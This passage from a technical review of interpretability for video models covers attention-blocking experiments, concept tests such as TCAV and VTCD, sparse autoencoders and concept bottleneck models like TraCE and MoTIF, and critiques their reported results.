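| Model | Unchanged | Layers 20–25 stronger | Layers 25–30 stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.6% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

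The image-trained model got worse in both ranges, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The 2.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL is also the best result from six ranges of layers. In a useful control, strengthening random heads in this model did not help.

The result for Qwen2.5-VL seems to conflict with *Causality Matters*, in which Shi and colleagues removed all the video tokens from layers 20 to 28 of a Qwen2.5-VL model with almost no loss on the same benchmark. If the model doesn't need the video in those layers, it is unclear why strengthening heads that read the video in layers 20 to 25 improves its answers. These heads may normally contribute too little to matter and become useful only when amplified. *Before It Fades* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In three models, temporal information peaked at a certain depth and then declined in later layers,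 and compensating for the decline improved answers about time. An improvement after strengthening a head therefore shows what the model could use, which may differ from what its ordinary decisions depend on.

### What an intervention proves

If blocking a link makes the answer worse, the answer depended on that link for this model and these questions. The result does not show what information the link carried. The link between two frames of the bottle clip might carry the direction of movement, or only the fact that the same bottle is in both.

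A block that leaves the answer unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because the information can take another route. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames in a single layer, the probability of the answer barely changed, but it dropped sharply when they blocked 5, 9 or 13 neighbouring layers. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so information from earlier layers remains available and a later layer can still pass it between frames. Testing only single layers would have wrongly suggested that the frames hardly interact. Near-duplicate frames cause the same problem, because blocking one leaves much the same information available in another.

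Blocking can also do damage by giving later layers states that never occurred in training, much as a grey frame can disturb a model. Comparing the effects on different skills helps to detect this. *Lost in Adaptation* (2026) weakened the attention output of selected layers in two models and tested them on LVBench, a long-video benchmark. When the output was reduced to 40% of its normal strength, LongVA-7B's reasoning score fell by 35.1% and its score on other skills by only 2.7%, so the effect was quite specific to reasoning. When the output was removed completely from InternVL3-8B, reasoning fell by 58.2% and other skills by 35.2%, which looks more like general damage.

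The choice of questions also limits the results. The main analyses in *Map the Flow* and *CIRCUITPROBE* use questions that the models answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it can't remove lucky guesses, since a random guess between two options is right half the time. It also leaves out wrong answers, which are the decisions people most want explained.

Kim and colleagues looked separately at errors in two tasks. For some errors, blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less probable, so the exchange between frames had contributed to the mistake. For others, it made the wrong answer more probable, which they interpret as reliance on static cues. The later route from the question to the answer looked much the same as in correct decisions. They conclude that errors tend to arise early, while the model is combining the frames. In the study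 of directional motion blindness, by contrast, a probe could still read the direction from the state that produces the answer. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different models and the point where the information fails to have an effect may vary between models.

The same layers may therefore not do the same work in other models. Most of these experiments used open models with 4 to 13 billion weights, because blocking and swapping require access to the internal states. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) identifies a mechanism behind temporal failures in open Qwen models, but explicitly does not claim that closed models with the same failures share it.

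Most of the figures above are also averages over many questions, and information may have followed a different path in a particular decision. For the bottle clip, a researcher could replace the states of the word "bottle" and of the answer options with those from the reversed clip, across a wide range of middle layers. If the answer changed to "left to right", this decision depended on information about direction in those states. If the answer did not change, that information could still have reached it through other tokens.

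## Finding concepts inside trained video models

Concept methods look for meaningful content in a model's internal states, because blocking attention alone can't reveal it. Kowal separates two questions these methods can answer. The first is how much the model relies on a chosen concept, such as a swinging racket, when it assigns a label. The second is which concepts the model relies on at all, when the user has no list to start from.

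A complete list of concepts would be hard to draw up for video because it would have to cover objects, colours, positions, changes such as flickering lights, and combinations such as an object moving in a certain direction. Kowal adds that labelling all of these pixel by pixel would take a lot of work.

### Testing a concept that someone has named

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard test for image classifiers, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). (This is not the team behind *V-JEPA-LM* or *Map the Flow*.) It has four steps:

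1. **Collect examples.** The user gathers inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random inputs. For one class, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. **Find a direction.** A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, represents the concept.
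3. **Measure the sensitivity.** For each input x of the class, the method calculates how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
4. **Count.** The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this change is positive.

The sensitivity in step 3 is a directional derivative,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations, h is the class score computed from them, and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one input is (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the input counts as positive. If 24 of 30 inputs do, the TCAV score is 0.8.

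The score counts only the sign of each input's sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 weighs as much as one of 10, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that the concept accounts for 80% of the decision. Close to the output, the score for a given direction can also be forced to exactly 0 or 1. This happens when a single linear layer turns the activations into class scores, because the gradient is then the same for every input.

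Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even if neither shows a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they keep a concept only if the concept's average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

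To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where high accuracy meant that a network had relied on the image. All four networks relied on the image for cabs, but for cucumbers this depended on how reliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment covers a very simple choice between two cues, but few concept methods have been tested on models where the researchers knew roughly what the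 model used.

### Still rackets and moving rackets

For video, the examples have to show movement. For their Video-TCAV, Saha and colleagues used the object detector YOLO-v7 to build examples of three concepts (a person, a racket and a ball) from Kinetics-400 videos labelled "playing tennis". For the still version of each concept, they cropped the object from one frame and repeated the crop to make a video. For the moving version, they followed the same object through consecutive frames and cropped it from each, then centred the smaller crops and padded them to match the largest. They checked every clip by hand because the detector makes mistakes.

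They then tested three layers of Video Swin with 30 tennis videos and 25 to 30 clips per concept. They used a relative version of TCAV, which trains each direction to separate one concept from the others in the comparison. The random concept kept some importance up to the last layer with still examples, but had almost none there with moving ones. When they compared the still and moving versions of the same concept directly, the moving version dominated in most layers, and completely in the last.

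That last result is weaker than it sounds. In a comparison between two concepts, the two directions are opposites, so every video must count towards one or the other, however small the difference. Near the output, the gradient also varies little from video to video, so nearly all the videos tend to count towards the same concept. Finally, a crop repeated for a whole clip is unlike anything in Kinetics, so the direction from still to moving rackets may partly be the direction from frozen to ordinary video, which would raise the score for many actions besides tennis.

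The cropping also removes most of an object's path across the picture, which matters for other actions. If someone cropped the bottle clip this way, the bottle would stay in the centre of every crop while the table slid past behind it. The examples would still show that the bottle moves relative to its surroundings. Saha and colleagues tested one action and one model, and they call for experiments with others. "Pushing something from right to left" would be a more demanding choice than tennis, which a model can recognise from a court and a racket.

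### Clustering pieces of video

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thought of. Ji, Wang and Kato, in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (2023), take examples of concepts from the videos instead. They divide each of 200 training videos of one class into superpixels that extend over time, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 pieces). They discard near-duplicates, place each remaining piece alone on a plain background of average colour, and run it through the network. They then group pieces with similar features into 25 clusters per class and treat each cluster as a concept. The 40 pieces nearest a cluster's centre are used to calculate that concept's TCAV score.

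For "bending back", the two highest-scoring concepts (0.94 and 0.89) showed body parts and the bending movement, and the two lowest (0.26 and 0.25) showed mostly background. People would expect this result whatever the network relied on, so a better test is to add concepts to a blank video, or remove them from a real one, and see how often the network recognises the action. Ji and colleagues did this with three networks on ten classes from Kinetics-700. The table shows accuracy after adding or removing five concepts.

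| Network (accuracy on full videos) | Change | Highest-scoring concepts | Random concepts | Lowest-scoring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D (79.6%) | added | 58.5% | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| C3D | removed | 43.5% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| R3D-18 (75.6%) | added | 46.7% | 41.3% | 41.5% |
| R3D-18 | removed | 24.4% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| I3D (85.6%) | added | 61.9% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| I3D | removed | 41.9% | 44.0% | 46.3% |

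The highest-scoring concepts matter more than random ones in all six comparisons, but the differences are only 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points, or 7 to 26 of the 480 test videos. The order is partly reversed when a single concept is added. For I3D, the highest-scoring concept alone gave 23.3%, and the lowest-scoring one gave 25.4%. Ji and colleagues conclude that the method reveals which concepts the networks focus on, but these results support only the much weaker claim that the ranking is somewhat better than chance.

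One possible reason is the choice of examples used to find the directions. The concept examples are small pieces on a plain background, while the random examples are complete videos from another dataset. A linear classifier can separate the two by the plain background alone, so all 25 directions may share a large component unrelated to hands or watches. Random pieces on the same background would be a better contrast.

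For R3D-18 and I3D, the features come from the pooling layer, which in the standard designs feeds a single linear layer. A single direction should therefore score either 0 or 1. Ji and colleagues used 50 groups of random videos, so scores between 0 and 1 for these networks may come from averaging over 50 slightly different directions. Such a score would measure how stable the direction is rather than how many videos the concept influences.

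### Tubes of features in a transformer

Superpixels follow colour, and a model may divide the scene quite differently. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, therefore divide the model's features instead of its pixels. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), works on each attention head of each layer separately:

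1. **Cut each video into tubes.** The method groups neighbouring positions with similar features into about 12 connected regions, which extend over space and time. It then averages the features in each tube.
2. **Cluster the tubes.** Tubes from 30 videos go into one matrix factorisation, which finds a small number of typical feature vectors. Each of these is a concept.
3. **Rank the concepts.** The method masks many randomly chosen concepts at once, in all layers and heads, and records how much worse the model does. It repeats this 4,000 times or more.

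The importance of concept i is

sᵢ = (1/K) · Σ (performance without masking − performance with mask k)

where K is the number of masks and the sum runs only over those that include concept i.

Masking many concepts at once is necessary because transformers have overlapping heads. Suppose concepts A and B, in different heads, both follow the bottle. Masking either one alone changes nothing, but masking both lowers the model's confidence by 0.6. A third concept, C, has no effect. If each of the eight possible masks occurs once, two of them include both A and B. A and B each score (0.6 + 0.6)/8 = 0.15, whereas masking them one at a time would give 0. C scores 0.6/8 = 0.075 because it is in one of the two masks that lower confidence. A concept with no effect can therefore have a positive score, and only the order of the scores is informative.

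Kowal and colleagues tested the importance ranking by removing concepts one at a time, starting with either the most or the least important. They applied this to TCOW, which tracks objects that disappear behind or inside others, and to a VideoMAE model trained to recognise actions in Something-Something v2. For comparison, they replaced the tubes with random crops, a common choice for images.

| Concepts and ranking | TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
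|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, masked one at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, many masked at once | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubes, many masked at once | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

For VideoMAE, the change in ranking makes the largest difference. The tubes mainly help identify the most important concepts. The new ranking has an advantage in this test because both measure what happens when many concepts are missing. Ranking by gradients did about as well for TCOW but much worse for VideoMAE.

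Removing up to 70% of the least important concepts raised VideoMAE's accuracy on the target class. Kowal and colleagues applied this to six classes in which something spills or overflows. They ranked the heads on training videos and removed the bottom third, which raised accuracy on new videos from 37.1% to 41.4% with a third less computation. With half the heads removed, accuracy was 37.8%. They attribute the improvement to discarding concepts irrelevant to these classes, which makes the predictions more robust. The discarded heads may instead have supported rival labels. A model that always predicted "spilling" would do very well on spilling videos, so distinguishing these explanations would require measuring accuracy on the other 168 classes.

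### What the tubes show

For "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept covered the object until it fell, then both the object and its container. The second formed a ring that covered the container but not the object. Kowal and colleagues interpret these two concepts as a mechanism for distinguishing dropping something *into*, *behind* and *in front of* something else. The third, found in an early layer, covered a fixed region of the picture regardless of what was there.

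They also looked for concepts shared by four models: TCOW, the VideoMAE action classifier, a VideoMAE trained without labels, and InternVideo, which was trained on videos and images paired with text. They compared concepts by the intersection over union (IoU) of their tubes. Early layers divided the clip into regions by position and time. Middle layers followed individual objects, and some concepts followed hands in every model except TCOW, which was trained only on synthetic scenes. In deep layers, three models picked out a container before anything fell into it. One of them was the VideoMAE trained without labels, although nobody had trained it to recognise containers.

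The search found 40 matching sets of four concepts, with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. This difference is less impressive than it seems because the search kept only sets with an overlap above 15%, so their average had to exceed 15%. A fairer comparison would count how many sets pass the threshold when the models' concepts are paired with the wrong videos.

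TCOW allows a more direct check, because a model that tracks hidden objects should represent targets and containers. The best-matching VTCD concept overlapped with the true containers by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% for TCOW's own output, while random crops reached 43.3%. For targets, the best-matching concept reached 19.2%, TCOW's output 36.8% and random crops 3.0%.

A tube shows where and when a concept occurs but, like a heat map, leaves uncertain what the concept is. If a tube follows the bottle in the bottle clip, the features inside it may encode the bottle's shape, position or movement, and masking the tube removes all three. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has difficulty with concepts that aren't confined to one area. Camera movement is an example.

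### Sparse autoencoders and flickering features

A sparse autoencoder describes every patch of the clip as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, instead of dividing the clip into regions. One patch can therefore be "hand", "moving" and "near the edge" at once. Kowal explains that the dictionary has more entries than the model has channels because networks seem to store more concepts than they have channels.

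Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such dictionaries on DINOv2, an image model applied frame by frame, and on VideoMAE. For a patch with activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = the 64 largest values of ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c), with all others set to 0

x̂ = W₂z + b

The encoder W₁ turns the 768 numbers in x into 6,144 feature values, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The decoder W₂ rebuilds x approximately, as x̂, from the 64 values that remain. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a term that keeps features from going unused. To interpret a feature, a person looks at the clips that activate it most. One feature responded to flat surfaces in many different actions, and another to the hand in clips of someone pushing something off a table.

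The evidence that most features are this clear is mixed. A common measure of clarity is how similar a feature's top clips are to one another. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.35 when each model was used to measure similarity for its own features. When the researchers used CLIP for both, all the scores were 0.67 or 0.68. So VideoMAE's features are no clearer than DINOv2's, and we would need a score for random groups of clips to tell whether 0.68 is high. Few features correspond to a single action. Among a feature's top eight clips, the most common action label occurred only 1.36 times on average, compared with 1 if every clip showed a different action.

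The features also flicker from one frame to the next. In DINOv2, the correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames was 0.435 for the original activations but 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to the strict limit of 64 active features. Suppose two features have values of 0.50 and 0.49 in one frame, and only one place is left. If the values swap in the next frame, the first feature disappears and the second appears, although the scene has hardly changed. A feature for "hand pushing object" might be present in frame 3, gone in frame 4 and back in frame 6, which would make it a poor basis for describing an event.

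### What the temporal training changes

To make the features more stable from frame to frame, Dokme and Vishwanath added a training term that rewards features for being more similar to those at the same position in neighbouring frames than to those of other patches. They also tried a grouped dictionary, in which the first 20% of the entries must reconstruct the activations on their own. The table shows results for DINOv2 on 10,000 clips from Something-Something v2, with the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the action in the last column.

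| Features | Variance rebuilt | Correlation between frames | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 45% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With temporal term | 32% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With temporal term and groups | 33% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for steadiness | 28% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Steadier features describe the activations less completely. Even the standard autoencoder leaves out more than half the variance in the activations, so the explanation omits whatever the model stores there. The features in the last row are steadier than the model itself, which is not obviously desirable. When the bottle slides from one patch to the next, the features at both positions should change, and the temporal term discourages this.

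The highest probe accuracy among 29 settings was 21.3%, a gain of 3.9 points over the original activations. It came from a version that also rewards similarity between horizontal neighbours, with both terms at a high weight (0.5). The standard autoencoder accounts for 1.7 of the 3.9 points. On the same dataset, VideoMAE's probe accuracy rose from 29.2% to 32.4%, but the temporal term made almost no difference, probably because VideoMAE had already learned from video. On Kinetics-400, DINOv2's original activations did best, with 33.3%, compared with 28.3% for the standard features and 30.5% with the temporal term. Dokme and Vishwanath suspect that this is due to camera movement, which changes what appears at a given position.

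Temporal training does not explain the other headline result, a 2.8-fold improvement in finding videos from text. With DINOv2 on Something-Something v2, the first video returned was correct for 4.6% of queries using the original activations, 13.0% using the standard autoencoder and 13.1% using the temporal one. Size explains much of this gain, since the autoencoders give the linear map 6,144 features to use instead of 768. With the rebuilt activations, which have 768 numbers again, the figure was 5.4%. Only 0.8 of the standard autoencoder's 8.4-point gain remained, though the researchers take this as proof that the gain is not merely a matter of size.

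Neither gain shows that the dictionary entries are meaningful. In another control, the researchers fixed the decoder at random values and trained only the encoder. The probe was then right 19.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% with a fully trained dictionary.

### Readable but unused

A concept method can find a concept that is present in a model's states but does not explain its decisions. For example, a probe read direction almost perfectly from the states of the VideoLLMs that could not tell left from right. TCAV improves on a probe because the accuracy of its classifier in step 2 shows whether the concept is readable, and the derivative in step 3 shows whether the class score responds to it.

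Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, one for inward movement and one for the presence of a drawer. The model's score for "closing something" is three times the drawer number, so the gradient is (0, 3). A classifier trained on varied examples of inward movement finds the direction (1, 0). This direction captures the movement perfectly, but the score's derivative along it is 0, so TCAV correctly shows no sensitivity to inward movement.

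But if most of the examples of inward movement happen to show drawers, the classifier may find the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead. The derivative is then 1.8 for every clip and the TCAV score is 1, so movement appears to be decisive even though the model ignores it. Repeating the test with new random clips would not reveal the mistake, because the drawers are in the concept examples. The same clips played backwards would be a better contrast, since they contain the same drawers.

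Dokme and Vishwanath also switched features off. Removing the ten features with the largest weights from the temporal autoencoder lowered the probe's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random ones had no such effect. But this only changed the decisions of a probe the researchers had trained themselves, since DINOv2 doesn't classify actions. Removing the top 100 features lowered accuracy less, to 16.1%, which they attribute to positive and negative weights interacting. An equivalent test for a video model would change a feature inside the model, let the model finish its computation, and compare the effect on its own answer with that of an equally large random change. VTCD comes closer to this because its masks act on the model's own output.

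### Names and numbers

In TCAV, a person names the concept before the test, but the examples determine what the direction represents. Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the direction named "CEO" may have represented something closer to "suit".

Discovery methods find a concept first, and then someone names it by looking at a few tubes or top clips and deciding what they have in common. The ring-shaped concept in VideoMAE could be named "container", "thing that stays still while something falls", or "area around the object". All three names fit the clips that Kowal and colleagues show, but they wouldn't all fit others, such as a clip of an empty bowl. Checking a name therefore means writing down what it predicts and testing it on clips that weren't used to choose it. Some concepts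 may have no suitable name. Kowal suggests that a model could rely on patterns too complex for people to keep in mind, or on frequencies and colours that people can't distinguish.

The number of concepts found in a model also depends partly on the method's settings. Ji and colleagues ran their method twice on KTH, a collection of six simple actions such as jogging and boxing. With 25 clusters, adding the five highest-scoring concepts to a blank video gave an accuracy of 46.2%. With 15 clusters and coarser pieces, it gave 73.8%. They conclude that networks get more from large concepts when the resolution is low. But the second test showed the network more of the video, because five concepts are a third of 15 and only a fifth of 25. The lead over random concepts also shrank from 13.3 percentage points to 2.0.

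VTCD chooses the number of clusters automatically, based on how clearly they separate, but someone has to set the separation threshold, the number of tubes and how compact the tubes should be. Dokme and Vishwanath fixed their dictionary at 6,144 entries with 64 active and note that other values might change their results. A larger dictionary might split "hand" into left and right hands, and a smaller one might merge it with "arm". Neither would be wrong, so a statement such as "the model used three concepts" means little without the settings used to find them.

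## Models that decide through concepts

Concepts found in a trained model may have no effect on its decisions, and people have to guess what to call each concept. A concept bottleneck model is designed to avoid both problems. Researchers define the concepts before training the classifier, and the model computes every label from the concept scores alone.

### From concept scores to a label

The encoder first turns the clip into a list of features, x. A concept layer then computes one score per concept, usually as a weighted sum of the features:

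z = W · x

Finally, a linear classifier adds up a total for each label k, and the label with the highest total wins:

total for label k = Σ wₖₘ · zₘ, summed over all concepts m

Each product wₖₘ · zₘ is the contribution of concept m to label k. These contributions, plus a constant in some designs, add up to the label's total, so listing them fully explains this last step.

Researchers usually start from an existing encoder and leave it unchanged. They train the concept layer to reproduce concept labels for the training videos, freeze it, and then train the classifier on the action labels. A penalty on the classifier's weights makes most of them zero, so each action label depends on fairly few concepts.

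In the invented case below, a hand pushes a capped bottle to the left, and the model has only two concepts and two labels.

| Concept | Score | Weight for "opening bottle" | Contribution | Weight for "pushing right to left" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottle cap | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| leftward motion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| Total | | | 2.33 | | 2.10 |

As the table shows, the model wrongly answers "opening bottle" because the cap outweighs the high score for leftward motion. If a user sets the cap's score to zero, the totals become 0.08 and 1.92 and the decision reverses. In the TraCE paper, Lee and colleagues report a real error of this kind, which they corrected by switching off the concept "bottle cap".

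Object concepts are easy to obtain because a language model can list their names. Motion is harder to put into words, and the systems below differ mainly in where their motion concepts come from.

### Motion in people's own words

CoDEx, the system in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, takes its concepts from written explanations. Crowd workers explained in a sentence or two why a video deserved its label. One set of videos shows baseball plays, and the other covers general categories. CoDEx turns the explanations into concepts in six steps:

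1. **Clean.** Remove explanations of corrupted or unlabelled videos.
2. **Extract.** Use a grammar parser to find short fragments that describe events, such as "the batter hit the ball".
3. **Complete.** Search all the explanations for each fragment, since the parser sometimes splits a sentence in the wrong place.
4. **Group.** Merge fragments that mean the same thing.
5. **Prune.** Add concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most information about the label, until the set holds a chosen share of the information in the full list.
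6. **Convert to numbers.** Give each video a 1 for every concept in its explanation and a 0 for every other concept.

Grouping by wording alone would merge "the ball passed inside the strike zone" with "the ball passed outside the strike zone", although they describe opposite calls. CoDEx therefore measures the distance between two fragments as

d = d_text + λ · d_label

where d_text is the difference in wording, d_label is the difference between the labels that the fragments occur with, and λ sets the balance.

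The researchers report an accuracy loss of less than 0.3% compared with standard models, and users preferred these concepts to those of the baselines. But a 0 may only mean that nobody mentioned the concept. The pruning step also favours concepts that predict the label, and the writers knew the label when they wrote. Some concepts may therefore mostly restate the label, which would make the small loss of accuracy less impressive.

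### Following each concept over time

CoDEx gives each concept one value for the whole video. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also uses text concepts but scores them separately in short windows, typically of 16 frames. Its system, MoTIF, gets the concepts from a vision-language model, which lists the objects and actions in up to five training videos per class. A concept's score in each window is the similarity between its embedding and the window's, so a concept such as "bow" has a series of scores over time.

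An ordinary transformer would mix the concepts at this point, and nobody could tell afterwards which one had mattered. MoTIF gives each concept its own attention instead. If x(u) is the concept's score in window u, its new score in window t is

Σ a(t, u) · v · x(u), summed over all windows u

The attention weight a(t, u) is proportional to exp(q · x(t) · k · x(u)), and q, k and v are three trained numbers that belong to this concept alone. The classifier then calculates a total for each label in each window and combines them:

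total for the video = log Σ exp(total in window t)

If a label's totals in four windows are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the result is about 2.3, and the first window accounts for 71% of the sum inside the logarithm. MoTIF can therefore show which concepts contributed to a decision and when. The timing can mislead, because a concept's score in one window already includes its scores from other windows. In a video of someone making a sandwich, the scores for "bagel" in many windows came from the same few moments.

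Knab and colleagues tested whether MoTIF can use frame order by giving it artificial sequences whose class depended only on that order. Shuffling reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 21.1%, close to the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The attention and pooling described above would give the same result in any order, so the model must also receive each window's position. On real videos, the model hardly relied on order. Shuffling the windows reduced accuracy by about 3 points on Something-Something v2 and by at most 0.2 points on UCF101.

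MoTIF's accuracy on Something-Something v2 is also low. Its best version with strictly separate concepts reached 40.4%, compared with 76.8% for VideoMAE V2, a standard video transformer. Knab and colleagues attribute the gap to keeping the concepts separate. When they let the concepts mix, accuracy rose by up to 10.1 points, but the most influential concepts then looked random. Even that gain would close less than a third of the gap, so the text concepts and their encoder probably account for much of the rest.

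### Poses in place of words

The clusters of pose sequences described earlier come from a bottleneck model called DANCE. It followed PCBEAR, by the same five researchers, which Knab and colleagues describe as using both static and moving poses as concepts.

DANCE adds objects and scenes to the poses. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of each action and asked which objects and scenes usually go with it. A vision-language encoder then estimated how well each suggestion fitted each training video, so nobody had to label concepts by hand.

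| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Same objects and scenes, motion in words | 89.9% | 97.7% | 65.3% | 83.7% |

The last row is the most useful comparison, because only the motion concepts differ. Poses did better than GPT-4o's phrases on all four datasets, by 5.4 points on HAA-100. The researchers also reversed a clip of someone bowing. DANCE changed its label to "burpee", based on poses that resemble standing up.

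### Paths of moving points

As described earlier, TraCE clusters the paths of moving points instead of poses. It finds these motion concepts in the training videos in four steps:

1. **Follow the points.** TraCE divides each video into segments and takes a short clip from the middle of each, usually of 16 frames. Starting from every pixel p₀ of the first frame, it adds up the optical flow F from frame to frame: pᵣ₊₁ = pᵣ + Fᵣ(pᵣ). The result is a list of 15 displacements.
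2. **Filter.** It keeps only the paths that start in the foreground, and then only the 5% of these with the most movement.
3. **Cluster.** It groups similar paths from all the training videos. Each cluster is one concept.
4. **Label.** It gives each video the share of its paths that falls into each cluster. If 150 of a video's 200 paths belong to one leftward cluster, that concept's label is 0.75.

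On Chiral SSv2, a set of 32 classes from Something-Something v2 in which paired classes differ by direction, paths of 32 frames gave an accuracy of 87.3% and paths of 16 frames gave 84.2%. Lee and colleagues still chose 16 frames because the longer paths tended to cover a whole action, and a concept that long would almost restate the label.

TraCE uses Qwen3-VL to list the objects and scenes visible in each training video. Some other models gave higher accuracy but untidy lists, with entries such as "a person sitting on the bed" among the objects. As in DANCE, a vision-language encoder supplies the concept labels. The concept layer learns to predict all three kinds of concept from the features of a frozen VideoMAE encoder, and a sparse classifier learns the actions.

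In TraCE, a high score for leftward motion means that the encoder's features for a clip resemble those of training videos with leftward paths. TraCE does not use optical flow to make a decision, so the score is not a measurement of movement in the clip.

### Matching concepts to answers

TraCE can use the same concepts to answer multiple-choice questions about a video. It combines the question with each possible answer, then uses a text encoder and a second concept layer to turn each combination into a list of relevance scores, which estimate which concepts the video should contain if the answer is right. TraCE sets negative scores to zero and scales both this list and the video's own list of concept scores to length 1 within each group of concepts. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the five largest products in each group. A trained weight determines how much each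 group counts.

Suppose there are only two motion concepts, "up and down" and "leftward", and a video's scaled scores for them are 0.8 and 0.6. If "pull-ups" depends only on the first and "pushing to the left" only on the second, their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and TraCE chooses "pull-ups".

Object and scene concepts have names, so a text model can estimate how relevant they are to an answer. Clusters of paths have no names, so TraCE learns their relevance by moving the scores for the correct answer closer to the video's scores and those for wrong answers further away.

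The video's concept layer also keeps changing during this training. One part of the training objective keeps its scores close to the original concept labels, but another rewards any change that helps the model pick the right answer, and this could gradually alter what a score means.

### What the concepts cost in accuracy

In action recognition, TraCE averaged 90.8% accuracy over four datasets, against 91.8% for the same encoder without concepts. DANCE averaged 89.8% in the same comparison. The difference was larger on the dataset of two-person interactions, where accuracy fell from 99.7% to 97.4% and errors rose roughly ninefold.

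On video questions, average accuracy was 74.4% with concepts and 74.0% without, a difference that Lee and colleagues do not consider significant. Three of the five datasets are for action recognition, and their only question is what action the video shows. On TOMATO, where guessing would give 25%, TraCE reached 37.0% and the baseline 35.9%. The baseline consists of small trained layers on top of frozen video and text encoders, rather than a VideoLLM, and it receives only four frames.

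Shortening the explanation lowers the model's accuracy. On Chiral SSv2, accuracy was 83.8% with an average of 25 concepts per label, close to the full model's 84.2%, but fell to 67.7% with five concepts. The paper's figures show only the three largest contributions, so a reader usually sees a small part of what determined the decision.

### Do decisions depend on the right concepts?

Researchers often test a bottleneck by switching off the concepts with the largest contributions. When Knab and colleagues removed the top concept from each video in Breakfast, a set of cooking videos, MoTIF kept 49.6% of its correct answers, compared with 98.9% when they removed a random concept. Removing the top five motion concepts changed 48.7% of TraCE's predictions on Chiral SSv2, while removing five random ones changed 3.7%.

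Arithmetic nearly guarantees these results. If a label's total is a sum of contributions, removing the largest ones must lower it the most. The test would give much the same results even if every concept had the wrong name.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test that depends on what the concepts mean. They gave each motion concept a fixed direction, taken from the most typical path in its cluster. They then removed the concepts for each video's true direction, the opposite direction, or randomly chosen wrong directions. They removed the same number of concepts from a given video in all three cases.

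| Concepts removed | Correct actions (572 videos) | Correct answers to questions (28 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| True direction | 56.9% | 23.9% |
| Opposite direction | 82.2% | 54.0% |
| Random wrong direction | 82.1% | 45.4% |

In action recognition, removing the concepts for the true direction lowered accuracy by 24.2 points, while neither control lowered it. This is good evidence that the decisions depend on these scores. The result for questions also supports this, but it is much weaker evidence because TraCE had answered only 13 of the 28 correctly before concepts were removed.

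Reversing the videos tests whether the scores follow the movement. TraCE switched to the opposite direction in 79.2% of cases, but in only 55.8% for upward motion. When it switched correctly, 80.1% of its five strongest motion concepts matched the new direction, compared with 32.8% when it did not.

Other results call for more caution. On STAR, a set of questions about everyday situations, removing the top 5% of motion concepts reduced accuracy from 53.4% to 12.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing all of them reduced it only to 24.7%. The selective removal does more damage because it targets the support for the chosen answer and leaves the support for the other answers. The full model had come to depend on motion concepts, but they were not necessary for its accuracy, since a version trained without them also scored 53.4%.

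A motion-only version of TraCE, trained on Chiral SSv2, was also tested on 65 videos from TOMATO without retraining. It was right on 28 of them (43.1%), and the baseline was right on 27 (41.5%).

### What participants preferred

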